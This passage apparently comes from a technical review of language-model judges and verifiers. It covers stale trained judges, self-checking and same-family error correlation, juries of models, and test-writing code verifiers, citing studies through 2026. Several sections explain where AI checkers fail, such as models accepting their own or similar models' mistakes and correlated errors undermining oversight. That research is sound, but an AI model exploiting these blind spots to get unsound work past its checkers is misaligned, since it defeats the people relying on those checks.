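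The untrained judges, which had no training data to become outdated, also scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on strong answers than on weak ones. Their average drop was 3.5 points, almost the same as the 3.6-point average for the judges trained on weak answers. Harder answers could therefore explain the entire decline of the judges trained on weak answers. The comparison is imperfect, though, because some untrained judges scored barely above the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

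RefreshAdvantage is the better measure of how much stale data hurts a judge's performance, because the old and retrained judges are tested on the same strong answers. It averages 4.1 points.

A judge may improve after retraining because it has learned the habits of the particular generators in the test, or because strong answers are better training material. Learning from subtle mistakes might force a judge to check the reasoning instead of relying on the superficial signs that could be enough to catch crude ones. Better material should also improve the judge's performance on old answers, so measuring that change helps distinguish the two explanations.

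Suppose strong training data add q points on any test, and suppose a judge gains m points whenever its training and test answers come from the same group. Then

retraining gain = q + m

change on old answers = q − m

and subtracting the second from the first leaves 2m. That difference is positive in all nine rows of the table, so matching the training data to the generator seems to have some value of its own.

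For the Ministral-8B judge with the combined recipe, better training material (q) contributes about 4.9 points of the 7.6-point gain and matching (m) about 2.8. For the 24B judge with the same recipe, matching contributes more, at 4.4 points compared with 1.5 for better material. Averaged over all nine combinations, matching contributes 2.6 points and better material 1.5. This calculation assumes that matching helps as much on weak answers as on strong ones, which cannot be tested with the four accuracies.

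CompatibilityShift supports the same conclusion. Eight of the nine judges trained on strong answers did 1.3 to 3.4 points better on strong answers than on weak ones. Before training, the same judges did worse on strong answers, so differences in difficulty alone cannot explain the reversal.

### Using the new judge on old answers

Teams that replace a judge often still need to evaluate older models, for example to keep a leaderboard comparable over time. On weak answers, three of the nine retrained judges beat their predecessors, by up to 2.1 points, and six did worse, by up to 3.3. Singh and colleagues conclude that a retrained judge can serve as a drop-in replacement with minimal loss. That seems fair for the 8B judges trained with DPO or the combined recipe. But the 24B judge lost 1.6 to 2.9 points under every recipe, and all three judges did worse after supervised fine-tuning.

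Two judges with the same average accuracy can still disagree about individual answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the effect of replacing Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as a reviewer of a fixed set of proposals. The switch replaced 59 percent of the proposals ranked in the top 30 percent. The new version gave 93 percent of all proposals the same score, so at least 23 of every 30 proposals in its top group had that score. These judges scored proposals instead of comparing pairs, and the two versions didn't differ only in training data, so the result doesn't contradict the finding about average accuracy. It does suggest checking a new judge's rankings as well as its average accuracy before relying on it.

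### Continued training

A team can train its old judge further on new answers instead of training a new judge from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this on DeepScaleR with DPO. They trained each weak-answer judge for one pass through the strong training set, which took about 1,000 steps. The judges trained from scratch had made three passes through their data, in 2,800 steps. The table shows accuracy on strong answers to new questions.

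| Judge | Weak answers only | Weak, then strong | Strong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Continued training recovered about half of the retraining gain for the Llama judge and almost none of it for the other two. Retraining from scratch was still 3.7 to 4.3 points better than continued training for all three judges. The paper nevertheless concludes that the advantage of retraining from scratch largely disappears, citing values of 0.0 points for Ministral-8B and 0.7 for Mistral-24B. But those values are the gains of continued training over the stale judge.

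The researchers also report that continued training improved FutureProof for every judge. This is true but partly misleading, because FutureProof is a gap between two accuracies and can improve when a judge gets worse on old answers. This happened with Ministral-8B, whose accuracy fell by 1.1 points on weak answers and did not rise on strong ones.

More training steps might have helped, but some of what the judges learned in the extra round seems to have been about the particular questions rather than the new generators. When the test reused training questions with newly sampled answers, continued training raised accuracy on strong answers by 2.5 to 3.3 points for all three judges. With a setting that let the judge move further from its starting point, Ministral-8B gained 4.9 points on familiar questions but lost 1.7 on new ones.

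### Fourteen subject areas

Singh and colleagues repeated the main comparison on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 areas, including law, business, psychology and the sciences. They trained new Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B judges on this set, so the comparison again tests response shift, not whether a judge trained on mathematics works in law. The weak generators were right 35 to 43 percent of the time and the strong ones 56 to 69 percent.

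The pattern was the same, but the differences were smaller. All six judges trained on weak answers did worse on strong ones, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. The untrained judges lost 1.3 and 1.4 points, so the strong answers being harder to judge could again explain most of the decline. Retraining improved scores by 1.3 to 4.4 points, and the 24B judge with the combined recipe gained the most. On old answers, the retrained judges ranged from 0.2 points worse to 1.4 points better than the judges they replaced.

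By the same calculation, about 1.0 point of the average 2.7-point gain comes from matching and 1.7 points from better training material. On these questions, a team would therefore benefit from training on strong answers even if it mainly had to judge weak ones.

The researchers attribute the smaller effects to the subject matter, since MMLU-Pro depends more on knowledge and less on long chains of reasoning. That is plausible, but the training also differed. Each MMLU-Pro judge learned from 10,000 samples, a seventh as many as on DeepScaleR, and improved less over its untrained version, so it had a smaller gain to lose when the generators changed.

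### New questions

The same experiments measured the mildest form of question shift, in which new questions come from the same collection as the training questions. One test set reused training questions with newly sampled answers, and the other used questions the judge had never seen. The generators stayed the same.

On DeepScaleR, accuracy was lower on unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, and by 4.9 points on average. The largest drop, from 81.3 to 71.1 percent, was for the 24B judge with the combined recipe and strong training data. Changing generators reduced accuracy less. The old judges were 3.6 points less accurate on strong answers than on weak ones, and retraining raised accuracy by 4.1 points.

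This drop is also easier to interpret than the one between generators, because the unseen questions were barely harder than the familiar ones. Without special training, the scores of the Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B judges each changed by no more than half a point between the two question sets, and the Llama judge scored at most 1.7 points lower on the unseen set. Most of the drop must therefore come from what the trained judges had learned about the familiar questions.

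The judges may have learned the answers to specific problems. If a judge sees the same problem in several training pairs and the correct response always gives 14 as the answer, it can later pick the response that gives 14 without checking the reasoning. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it fits the fact that their most accurate judges usually had the largest drops.

On DeepScaleR, retraining improved the judges' results by an average of 6.2 points on questions they had seen in training, 1.5 times the gain on unseen questions. A team that evaluated its judges on the training questions would overestimate both their accuracy and the benefit of fresh data.

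On MMLU-Pro, the judges scored 1.1 to 4.5 points lower on unseen questions, averaging 2.8 points lower. That is about three times the average drop from weak to strong answers and about the same as the retraining gain. Untrained judges also lost up to 1.4 points on these questions, so question difficulty explains a little more of the drop here.

A team can train a judge on a new generator's answers to existing questions, but not on its answers to future ones. One alternative is to use a large general model that has not been specially trained as a judge. Huang, Bu and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that specially trained judges could beat GPT-4 on test sets from their own domain but generalised less well.

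## Thirty-seven models checking one another without special training

Training a judge takes thousands of labelled comparisons, and the judge becomes somewhat less useful when the generators change. An alternative that avoids this training is to prompt a model that can already solve the problems to check another model's answers. A trained verifier is worth training only if it beats this baseline. A prompted verifier isn't trained on a particular generator's outputs, but it still makes mistakes, and some may be the same ones it is supposed to catch.

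Lu and colleagues used 37 open models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to measure the effect of that overlap. The models both solved problems and checked solutions. The prompt, which included no answer key, told the verifier to act as a teacher evaluating a student's answer, reason step by step and finish with "correct" or "incorrect". The nine sets of problems covered school and competition mathematics, common sense, science and social science, along with three computer-generated tasks: Sudoku grids, small logic puzzles and multiplying 4×4 matrices.

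### Same model, same family, different family

The main comparison used 21 models from four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. All had been through post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length. Lu and colleagues chart the verifier gains but don't give averages. The charts clearly show that gains were smallest when a model checked its own solutions, slightly larger when it checked those of other models in its family, and largest when it checked those of models from other families. The strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from self-checking.

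Verifier accuracy alone would not have shown this. A model that solves 80 percent of the problems and then approves all its own answers is 80 percent accurate as a verifier, but its gain is zero. In the experiments, better solvers were generally more accurate verifiers, but they also accepted more of the wrong answers that came from themselves or their own family. They accepted slightly fewer of the wrong answers from other families.

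Post-training had a similar effect. It improved problem solving by 35 percent on average for the Qwen3 models and by 8 percent for the Qwen2.5 models. In both families, it also raised the false acceptance rate and lowered the gain in self-checks, while checks on other families improved.

Some of the pairs labeled cross-family share much of their early training. The four DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model, yet a DeepSeek model checking a Qwen2.5 model counts as cross-family. An unrelated verifier might therefore help more than these results suggest.

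### Why a model misses its own mistakes

In case studies, Zhou and colleagues saw verifiers work out their own answer to the problem and compare it with the one under review. A verifier that did only this would accept a wrong answer whenever it made the same mistake itself:

false acceptance rate = w × s

Here w is the share of the generator's wrong answers that fall on questions the verifier also gets wrong, and s is how often the two then give the same wrong answer. A verifier from another family might have w = 50 percent and s = 40 percent, and so accept 20 percent of wrong answers. For a model checking itself, the values might be 90 and 80 percent, and it would accept 72 percent. (These numbers are invented, and real verifiers also read the reasoning, so the formula is only a rough guide.)

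Even unrelated models often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on the first leaderboard (33 percent expected by chance) and 42 percent on the second (13 percent expected by chance). Agreement was 2 percentage points higher on the first leaderboard and 7 higher on the second when both models came from the same company. The overlap can be larger in a specialised subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

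Lu and colleagues also tested similarity directly. They converted the solutions of 12 models into numerical vectors that roughly capture what a text is about, then measured how close each verifier's solutions were to each generator's. The closer they were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose.

They repeated the test with a different measure, the probability that the verifier assigns to the generator's text. For cross-family pairs, as this probability rose, false acceptance rose (fitted slope +0.459) and gain fell (−0.183). Within families, false acceptance also rose (+0.238), but gain hardly changed (+0.043), perhaps because it was already small.

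Similarity could be standing in for ability here, since two strong models will resemble each other simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, dealt with this by subtracting the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each got 60 percent of four-option questions right and their errors were independent, they would agree on about 41 percent of the questions. Both would be right on 36 percent and would pick the same wrong option on 5 percent. If they actually agree on 70 percent, their similarity is 0.49.

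Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key, and gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being marked, the correlation between similarity and marks was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored 51 percent on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent. Goel and colleagues say that this does not establish that similarity causes higher marks. Establishing that would require a way to make a model less similar to the judge without also making it worse.

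*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a newer medical study, found the same tendency in rankings. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and favoured answers from its own model family by about as much. This happened even when the model names were hidden. Showing the names slightly reduced the bias, so the cause seems to be the content or style of the answers rather than the names.

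Lu and colleagues propose another reason self-checks add so little for reasoning models: these models already check their work while solving. The researchers searched solutions for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found at least one in 96 percent of Qwen3's outputs and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of outputs from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Errors that survive the first round of checking are presumably ones the model cannot detect, so a second round finds little. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from four model families that differ in many other ways, and a model can write "wait" without checking anything.

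### Difficulty, generator strength and verifier strength

Zhou and colleagues asked what else determines whether a prompted verifier works. They used 14 open models and GPT-4o, each as both generator and verifier, on 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. They defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it, with 64 attempts per model.

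On easier problems, verifiers accepted more of the correct solutions but were no better at rejecting wrong ones. This is consistent with their tendency to solve the problem first and then compare answers. On a hard problem, the verifier's own answer is usually wrong, so it rejects correct solutions that disagree with it.

On hard reasoning questions with few options, the verifiers did worse than a coin flip. For example, a verifier that always gets a three-option question wrong will reject every correct answer. When the generator is also wrong, both have picked from the same two wrong options, so they disagree about half the time and the verifier rejects about half of the wrong answers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on correct and wrong answers, is therefore about 25 percent.

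The generator's strength mattered most for catching errors. Qwen2.5-72B missed far more of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions than of Llama-3.1-8B's. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that the difference may be so large partly because Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same family. But family can't be the whole explanation, because nearly all the verifiers had more trouble with stronger generators in all three subject areas. Two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before giving a verdict also did worse with stronger generators.

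A weak generator can therefore nearly catch up with a stronger one if the same verifier filters both models' answers. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B led Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points before filtering and by 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered their answers.

A stronger verifier helped mainly on problems of medium difficulty, where verification accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65 percent. When the generator was Qwen2.5-72B, filtering gained at most about 10 points, whether the verifier was GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The leading models of December 2026 would easily solve most of these hard problems, so the thresholds are out of date, but the same pattern may well recur with problems that are hard for current models.

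Lu and colleagues also found larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions of fact. Checking a finished Sudoku takes far less work than solving it, but checking a claim about chemistry takes much the same knowledge as answering the question. Prompted verifiers are therefore a weaker baseline in knowledge-heavy subjects.

### How much a different family helps

Among 2026 models, errors appear only slightly more correlated within a family than across families. Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied a pool of 15 models that included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of fairly easy benchmarks, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. In a larger pool of 67 models, every model failed the same 17 of 330 MATH-500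 problems, though a faulty answer key could explain some of these failures.

Goel and colleagues had already found, across 130 models, that mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same on the leaderboards they studied. If that trend continues, picking a verifier from another company will protect less against shared errors.

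Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much protection lower correlation provides. Suppose two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both accept the same 9.8 percent. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2 percent. Lowering each model's error rate to 15 percent, with ρ still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8 percent, so a modest improvement in accuracy can reduce shared errors more than switching to a model from another family.

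Measurements by Gorbett and colleagues were in line with this. They had 15 open models judge the same true and false statements, and used a small classifier called a probe to read each verdict from the model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. It ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so which models are paired matters far more than whether they are related.

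The tasks differ, which may explain the apparent conflict with Lu and colleagues' findings. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiment, neither model had written the statements. When a model checks its own solution, it judges an argument it has already accepted once, so its errors are likely to overlap more. The formula also helps explain how stronger models can be better cross-family verifiers even as their mistakes become more alike, since their lower error rates can outweigh the higher correlation.

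*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how well models review longer documents. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the 30 documents, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. GPT-5.4 was not significantly better at finding the errors than a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6 that could not see the original conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from another company, did no better than Claude either.

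However, the two stronger reviewers found partly different errors. One review from each caught 57 percent of the planted errors, compared with 43 percent for two reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4's ability may explain the improvement just as well as its independence from Claude. Planted errors are also an easy test of self-review, because they are not mistakes that Claude made and failed to notice.

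The way a check is set up can matter as much as the choice of model. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several ways a model can usefully check its own work on long tasks. It can compare multiple attempts and investigate where they disagree, look up a source for a specific claim, or follow a checklist that people drew up from past failures. Each gives the verifier information or a focus that the generator lacked.

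### Prompted models against trained verifiers

Another way to use models without special training is to have several solve the problem independently and keep the answer they agree on. Ning Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tried this with 12 candidate solutions per problem from Qwen3-235B. The panel consisted of Qwen3-235B itself, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. The panel members never saw the candidates, so strictly speaking they did not verify them. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each method selected a correct answer.

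| Selection method | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator scores its own candidates | 30.0 | 62.2 | 93.2 | 26.3 |
| Majority vote among the candidates | 36.7 | 65.4 | 95.2 | 33.3 |
| Agreement among the panel | 56.7 | 72.6 | 96.6 | 35.9 |
| Best possible choice | 56.7 | 79.1 | 98.6 | 53.0 |

The generator's own scores did worse than majority voting on all four benchmarks. The panel did better, and the results were similar when DeepSeek-V3.2 was the generator. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the panel's 20-point lead over majority voting on that benchmark is a difference of six problems.

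Some of the improvement comes from using better solvers. When a panel answered the AIME 2024 problems directly, it got 70 percent right, more than any method could have scored by choosing among Qwen3-235B's candidates. But Liu also compared panels of similar accuracy and size, and attributed most of the advantage to models making different mistakes.

Liu then compared the panel with four trained verifiers, including the 7B and 72B Qwen step-checkers discussed earlier. The panel matched the best of them on MATH-500, which is close to their training material, and beat them all on GPQA, which is not. This makes the panel, which needs no training, a demanding baseline for trained verifiers. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the panel calls several large models on every question, and those models are newer than most of the trained verifiers.

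Adding more models soon stops helping, because their errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × φ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole test. In the Colombian law study, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98 percent of the questions.

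Proofs have no final answer for a panel to agree on, so a model has to read them. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller models were within about 10 percent of frontier models in balanced accuracy, but gave less consistent verdicts. Combining several different checking prompts brought Qwen3.5-35B level with Gemini 3.1 Pro without training. So when a trained verifier beats its base model, and the base model was given only a single standard prompt, some of the lead may be due to a poor prompt.

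### Why trained verifiers seem to show the opposite

Prompted verifiers do best with generators unlike themselves, while the trained judges of the previous section did best on answers like those they were trained on. These findings are compatible because the first is about how closely the verifier's own mistakes resemble the generator's, and the second is about how closely the test answers resemble the training answers.

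A model that checks its own work finds its usual mistakes plausible. Training can correct this by giving the model thousands of a generator's plausible mistakes, each labelled as wrong. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier came from the same GPT-3 family as its generator, which ought to make it a poor checker, but it helped a great deal after training on labelled samples of that generator's solutions.

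A verifier can have both advantages if its base model comes from a different family than the generator it will check and it is trained on that generator's outputs. Singh and colleagues' judges came close to this, since they learned from other models' answers and did better when their training data matched the generators in the test.

The reverse combination is a verifier that shares the generator's base model but was trained on a different model's solutions. The two RLHFlow step-checkers are examples when they guide Llama-3.1-8B, but they are poor at finding errors in any model's solutions, so their failure there is weak evidence about the combination itself.

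It is unclear whether labelled training removes a model's tendency to miss its own family's mistakes or only reduces it, because none of these studies independently varied the verifier's base model and the source of its training solutions. A direct test would train four verifiers for one generator, two that share its base model and two that don't. In each pair, one verifier would be trained on the generator's own solutions and the other on a different model's.

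## A code verifier tested on errors from unfamiliar sources

The verifiers in the previous sections judge a solution by reading it. A code verifier can instead write a test and run the program. An unfamiliar coding style does not affect a test's result, which depends only on what the program does. But a test covers only the cases its writer thought of, and a new generator may go wrong in other cases.

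Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, measured how well a test-writing verifier handles errors from unfamiliar sources. They trained a coding agent, a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a software project. Given a bug report, the agent writes a repair and a test that should distinguish correct repairs from incorrect ones.

The agent uses Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model far weaker than the leading models of December 2026. The bugs come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (problem reports) from open-source projects. Each issue has reference tests, hidden from the agent, that determine whether a repair counts as correct. The researchers used 230 issues for training and 270 for evaluation. They first fine-tuned the agent on example repair attempts, which gave them a supervised baseline, then trained it further with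 reinforcement learning.

### A test that accepts a wrong repair

Suppose a theatre sells tickets at $10 and gives groups of 10 or more a 20 percent discount. A customer reports that a group of exactly 10 paid the full $100. The program contains the condition "more than 10", and the correct repair changes it to "10 or more". The table shows what groups pay after this repair and after three wrong ones.

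| Repair | 9 people | 10 people | 11 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 20% off for 10 or more | $90 | $80 | $88 |
| Wrong: 20% off for 9 or more | $72 | $80 | $88 |
| Wrong: 20% off for exactly 10 | $90 | $80 | $110 |
| Wrong: 10% off for 10 or more | $90 | $90 | $99 |

An agent might write a test that checks only whether 10 people pay less than $100. All three wrong repairs pass this test, though it looks sound because the original program fails it and the correct repair passes. A better test checks that 9 people pay $90, 10 people pay $80 and 11 people pay $88. Each wrong repair fails at least one of these checks.

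### How the agent learned to write better tests

During reinforcement learning, the agent made six attempts at each issue, each producing a repair and a test. The researchers generated eight altered versions of every repair, called variants. Some came from fixed rules that shift a boundary, change a value or alter the program's logic. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that stayed unchanged throughout, wrote the others.

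An altered program can still be correct, so the researchers ran the hidden reference tests on every variant and discarded those that passed. The remaining variants and any failed repairs from the agent's other five attempts formed a set of known wrong repairs. The agent never saw the reference tests or their results, but it was shown variants that its own test had missed and could revise its work up to three times.

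The reward for the test was

share of wrong repairs caught + 0.5 if it caught them all − penalty.

The agent lost 0.5 points if the test accepted its repair when that repair was wrong, and 0.25 if the test rejected a correct one. A variant counted as caught only if an assertion failed, so a crash earned nothing. In the theatre example, an agent with the correct repair would earn 0 for the first test and 1.5 for the second. A correct repair earned 3 points, enough to outweigh everything else in the reward.

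The researchers also gave credit to individual assertions. The assertions that catch a variant split one unit of credit equally, before weighting by error type. In the example, the assertion about 9 people gets 1 unit, the one about 10 people gets 0.5 and the one about 11 people gets 1.5. An assertion that only duplicates others gets less credit than one that catches something new.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct repairs raised the verifier's precision from 26.8 to 28.5 percent. Adding the reward for tests raised it to 38.4 percent, and adding credit for individual assertions raised it to 41.7 percent. The median test contained no assertions before reinforcement learning and 11 afterwards.

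### Four sources of wrong repairs

For the main transfer test, Mohsin and colleagues collected wrong repairs from four sources, each less like the training errors than the one before. The first used the same alteration rules as training, the second used rules held out of training, and the third was a model that had written no training variants. The fourth consisted of natural errors that other systems had made while trying to fix the bugs. Every version of the verifier was tested on the same repairs. The last column shows how many of the supervised baseline's misses disappeared after reinforcement learning.

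| Source of wrong repairs | Untrained: rejected | Supervised: rejected | Reinforcement learning: rejected | Reduction in missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar error types | 72% | 80% | 91% | 55% |
| Held-out error types | 64% | 73% | 84% | 41% |
| Excluded model | 58% | 68% | 79% | 34% |
| Natural errors, independent systems | 51% | 62% | 74% | 32% |

Mohsin and colleagues attribute the fall from 91 to 74 percent to the test errors becoming less like the training errors, rather than harder. But the untrained model's rejection rate fell more, from 72 to 51 percent, though it had not trained on any of these errors. The later sources must therefore be harder to judge, as strong generators' answers were for Singh and colleagues' judges. Testing every version of the verifier on the same repairs makes the comparison between versions fair, but it does not show how much of the fall is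 due to difference from the training errors and how much to difficulty.

Compared with the supervised baseline, reinforcement learning added 11 points for each of the first three sources and 12 for natural errors, so by this measure the benefit transferred fully. But the gain fell from 55 to 32 percent of the errors that the baseline missed, so some of what the agent learned was probably specific to the training errors. A developer who tested only on familiar error types would expect the verifier to miss 9 percent of wrong repairs, but it missed 26 percent of the natural ones.

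The verifier accepted 76 to 80 percent of correct repairs across the four tests, so it did not achieve its results by rejecting everything. In a separate experiment, the researchers also penalised individual assertions for rejecting correct repairs. The verifier then accepted 84 percent of correct repairs, up from 78 percent, and rejected 78 percent of natural errors, up from 74 percent.

Training on harder errors also helped. When the agent trained only on variants made by fixed rules, it learned to catch every variant on all its training issues, but its tests caught 66 percent of fresh variants on new issues. When it trained with variants from Claude, it caught every variant on only 88 percent of its training issues, but its tests caught 85 percent of the fresh variants. Near-perfect training results can therefore mean that the training errors were too easy.

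Mohsin and colleagues report a rejection rate of 87.4 percent on another set of repairs, which they likewise describe as natural errors from several generators. They do not explain why this differs from the 74 percent figure, and the lower figure is the safer guide to an unfamiliar generator. The labels also depend on the benchmark's reference tests, so a faulty repair that passes them counts as correct. Iyengar's results suggest that this happens more often with stronger generators. If so, the experiment leaves out some of those generators' subtlest errors.

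### Pairing the verifier with another generator

Mohsin and colleagues also tested combinations of the untrained and trained models, with either one writing the repairs and either one writing the tests. The table shows the share of the 270 evaluation issues that each combination solved.

| | Untrained verifier | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 31.9% | 36.5% |
| Trained generator | 38.5% | 43.0% |

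The trained verifier added 4.6 points with the untrained generator and 4.5 with the generator it was trained alongside. If it had adapted to the second generator's errors, it should have helped that generator more. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to 2.4 points, so a modest effect is still possible. The response shift is also mild, because both generators are versions of the same Qwen model. The researchers repeated their training on two smaller models, also from the Qwen family.

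In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained one agent to write tests and another to repair code, both built on Qwen3.5-35B. They separated the roles because an agent that checks its own work often repeats its mistakes in the check. For example, an agent that forgets about empty lists in its repair may leave them out of its test too. The test writer never sees the repair, and the repair agent uses the test results to revise its work but cannot change the test.

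The test writer's reward resembled the one Mohsin and colleagues used. A test earned nothing unless the original program failed it and the developers' repair passed it. A test that met both conditions earned more the better it separated correct from incorrect repairs produced in other attempts. The researchers trained the repair agent with hidden reference tests, so it had not adapted to the test writer before they combined the two. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved.

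| Source of the tests | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained test writer | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained test writer | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6, a stronger OpenAI model | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Hidden reference tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The trained test writer helped both repair agents, while the untrained one made both worse. After training, 62 percent of the writer's attempts produced a test that the original program failed and the developers' repair passed, up from 22 percent. A repair agent that follows a faulty test can spoil a good repair, much as a poor step-checker can lead a mathematical search away from sound reasoning. Here too, a stronger general model was hard to beat. Without this special training, GPT-5.6 wrote slightly more useful tests than the trained writer.

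### Other benchmarks and programming languages

Mohsin and colleagues had analysed all 500 issues, including the 270 used for evaluation, while developing their method, so they also tested the verifier on three other benchmarks. The table compares the supervised baseline with the version trained with reinforcement learning. On DeepSWE, the agent did not fully solve any of the 113 tasks, so the researchers used a looser definition of a correct repair, based on the tests that the original program had failed.

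| Benchmark | Precision before | Precision after | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 26.8% | 41.7% | 27.0% | 12.6% |
| DeepSWE | 23.1% | 38.6% | 21.1% | 11.1% |
| SWE-PolyBench | 17.5% | 26.8% | 18.1% | 11.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 21.0% | 24.7% | 20.9% | 12.7% |

The false acceptance rate fell to between 11 and 13 percent on every benchmark, which is good evidence that the verifier's skill transfers to new projects. Precision remained low because few of the candidate repairs were correct. The reported rates imply that only about one in ten were correct on SWE-bench Verified.

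Precision improved least on SWE-bench Pro, where it rose 3.7 points to 24.7 percent. The fall in false acceptance alone would have raised it to about 30 percent. The verifier probably also rejected more correct repairs, which the false acceptance rate does not measure.

Tao and colleagues tested a larger change, from Python to other programming languages. They had given their test writer special training only in Python, where 62 percent of its attempts produced a valid test. The rate was 67 percent in Rust, 58 percent in C++, 26 percent in C and 2 percent in Java. The issues differed between languages, and the researchers give no results for the model without that training in the other languages, so it is unclear how much of the training carried over. A test also has to run with each project's own tools, and the Java failures may be due more to that than to difficulty recognising a correct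 repair.

### Verifiers that read an agent's work

Running tests requires a working copy of each project, which can be slow and expensive to set up. Other verifiers only read the agent's work. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) introduced an early example. It reads a run, the full record of an agent's actions and their results, and predicts whether the repair is correct.

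Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, tested whether a verifier's training runs must come from the generator whose runs it scores. They trained verifiers on a generator's own runs, on runs by Claude Sonnet 4, or on a mixture. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved when each verifier chose among 32 runs, and the AUC, which is the probability that a verifier scores a random successful run above a random failed one.

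| Source of training runs | Qwen3-Coder-Flash: solved | AUC | Qwen3-Coder-Max: solved | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same generator | 58.6% | 0.785 | 71.0% | 0.727 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.2% | 0.778 | 70.6% | 0.728 |
| Mixture | 59.6% | 0.804 | 70.2% | 0.751 |

Training on the generator's own runs instead of Claude's gained 0.4 points, or two issues out of 500. Singh and colleagues' judges seemed to gain more from matching the training data to the generator, about 2.6 points on olympiad mathematics. One possible reason is that a run contains error messages and test results, which mean much the same whichever model produced them.

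*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment, with a verifier trained on runs by agents based on Qwen2.5-72B. Using the verifier to choose among five runs raised the Qwen agent's success rate from 23 to 32 percent and that of GPT-4o, which had supplied no training runs, from 22 to 34 percent. The test had only 50 issues, so GPT-4o's gain amounts to six issues. Written feedback may also transfer. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), a small critic trained on two agents' runs improved all six agents tested.

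In both scoring experiments, the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions) stayed the same. The scaffold affects what a run looks like. In *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that verifiers that read runs become tied to one agent's way of working. Their verifier reads only the issue and four proposed repairs at a time.

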